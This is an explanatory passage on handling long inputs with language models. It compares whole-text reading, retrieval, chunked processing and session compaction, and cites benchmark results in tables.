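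According to *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), an earlier comparison called LaRA found that the full text works better for reasoning and comparison, while retrieval is more reliable when the model should refuse because the document has no answer. A simple retrieval system may be enough. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites controlled comparisons in which well-tuned single-step retrieval matched elaborate systems that used the same number of tokens.

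### Splitting the text

A program can also have the model process each part of a text separately and then combine the results. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this on inputs of 128K tokens in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025). The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on a scale from 0 to 1. The measures differ by task, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | One pass | Retrieval (better of two methods) | Parts of 16K tokens |
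|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value by its key | 0.15 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Finding a number by rank, such as the second smallest | 0.09 | – | 0.57 |
| Open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Summarising | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Identifying a masked speaker in a dialogue | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Splitting helped most when each part could be processed independently. In the number task, Llama did better with the input split into 16K-token parts than the stronger GPT-4o did in one pass (0.33). Identifying the speaker depends on clues from the whole dialogue, and splitting separates those clues.

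Xu and colleagues describe the share of the ideal score that a split system keeps as a product of three factors:

share kept = task × combination × model

The first factor falls below 1 if splitting loses connections between the parts, the second if the final step combines the results badly, and the third if the model makes mistakes within a part. If the factors are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, multiplying them shows that the system keeps about 77 percent of the ideal score. Smaller parts usually reduce the model's mistakes but lose more connections.

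The instructions for each part also have to differ from the original question. To find the second smallest number in a list, the model must return the two smallest numbers from each part, because either one could be the second smallest overall. The final step then picks from these candidates. Overlapping neighbouring parts by 1,000 tokens did not consistently improve results.

The best size varied by task and model, but a small trial was enough to find a good one. Using only five documents for each size, Xu and colleagues chose 16K for Llama on open questions, the same size they found in the full search.

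*ChunkRank* (2026) shows that splitting a document can hurt answers to questions that combine several facts. On single-fact questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well with whole and split documents. On questions that required several facts, it scored 55.1 percent with the whole document and 34.6 percent with the parts. The test split documents of about 1,300 tokens into parts of at most 256, so it doesn't show how often splitting would fail with parts of 16,000 tokens.

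On the 24 GB card, a user could split a 100,000-token report into four parts of 25,000 tokens and process each separately with Qwen3 14B. This needs neither YaRN nor a quantized cache, and it takes a little over half the computation of processing the whole report at once. Splitting would work well for listing every deadline in the report. To check whether two distant chapters contradict each other, the user could put both in one prompt.

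A more flexible approach keeps the text in a file and lets the model write code that searches it and sends pieces to fresh copies of the model. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained Qwen3 30B-A3B to work this way on short tasks. The skills carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The same model improved less when it had to read the whole text in its own window. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 this way, which improved its results on eight difficult benchmarks by an average of 26.9 percent and roughly halved its token use.

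### Summarising a long session

In a long chat or agent session, software can replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Unlike retrieval, compaction selects what to keep before the next question arrives.

Even so, a summary can work better than truncation on small models. VG and PS, who developed the compaction software they tested, asked two models 239 questions about recorded sessions. These are the shares of correct answers:

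| Model | Full history | Shortened by truncation | Shortened with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 54.4% (64K window) | 51.5% (32K) | 57.7% (32K) |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 17.6% (32K window) | 24.7% (16K) | 33.5% (16K) |

The smaller model did better with truncation than with its full history, and better still with summaries. For the 9B model, the gain from summaries over truncation is probably real, but the gain over the full history could be due to chance. The smaller model wrote a usable summary in only 13 of 62 attempts, and the software used a mechanical extract in the rest.

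In the software-bug test, compaction raised the share of solved tasks from 41 to 53 percent in sessions long enough to need it. It had to start early, because in a follow-up with a window of about 56,000 tokens, a threshold of 48,000 triggered it in only 4 of 50 sessions. Most of the others ended before reaching that length. The gain also disappeared when sessions were limited to 45 minutes, since each summary typically took 161 seconds on a data-centre card and would probably take longer on a home computer.

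How much a summary loses depends on how short it is. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) had models cut the context to 10 percent of its original size partway through tasks that an agent could reliably solve. The agent then completed only 56.7 percent of them on average, and 68.5 percent with the best summariser. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found no meaningful difference between summarising at 160,000 tokens and at 380,000 for two frontier models with million-token windows. Both thresholds are far beyond what most home computers can hold, so the result gives little reason to expect the same with a 32,768-token window.

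A model that reads a long history badly can also summarise it badly. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that summaries of a 96,000-token context tend to be short and inconsistent. Summarising earlier or in smaller parts reduces this problem. Keeping the original text in a file lets the user or the model look up details the summary left out.
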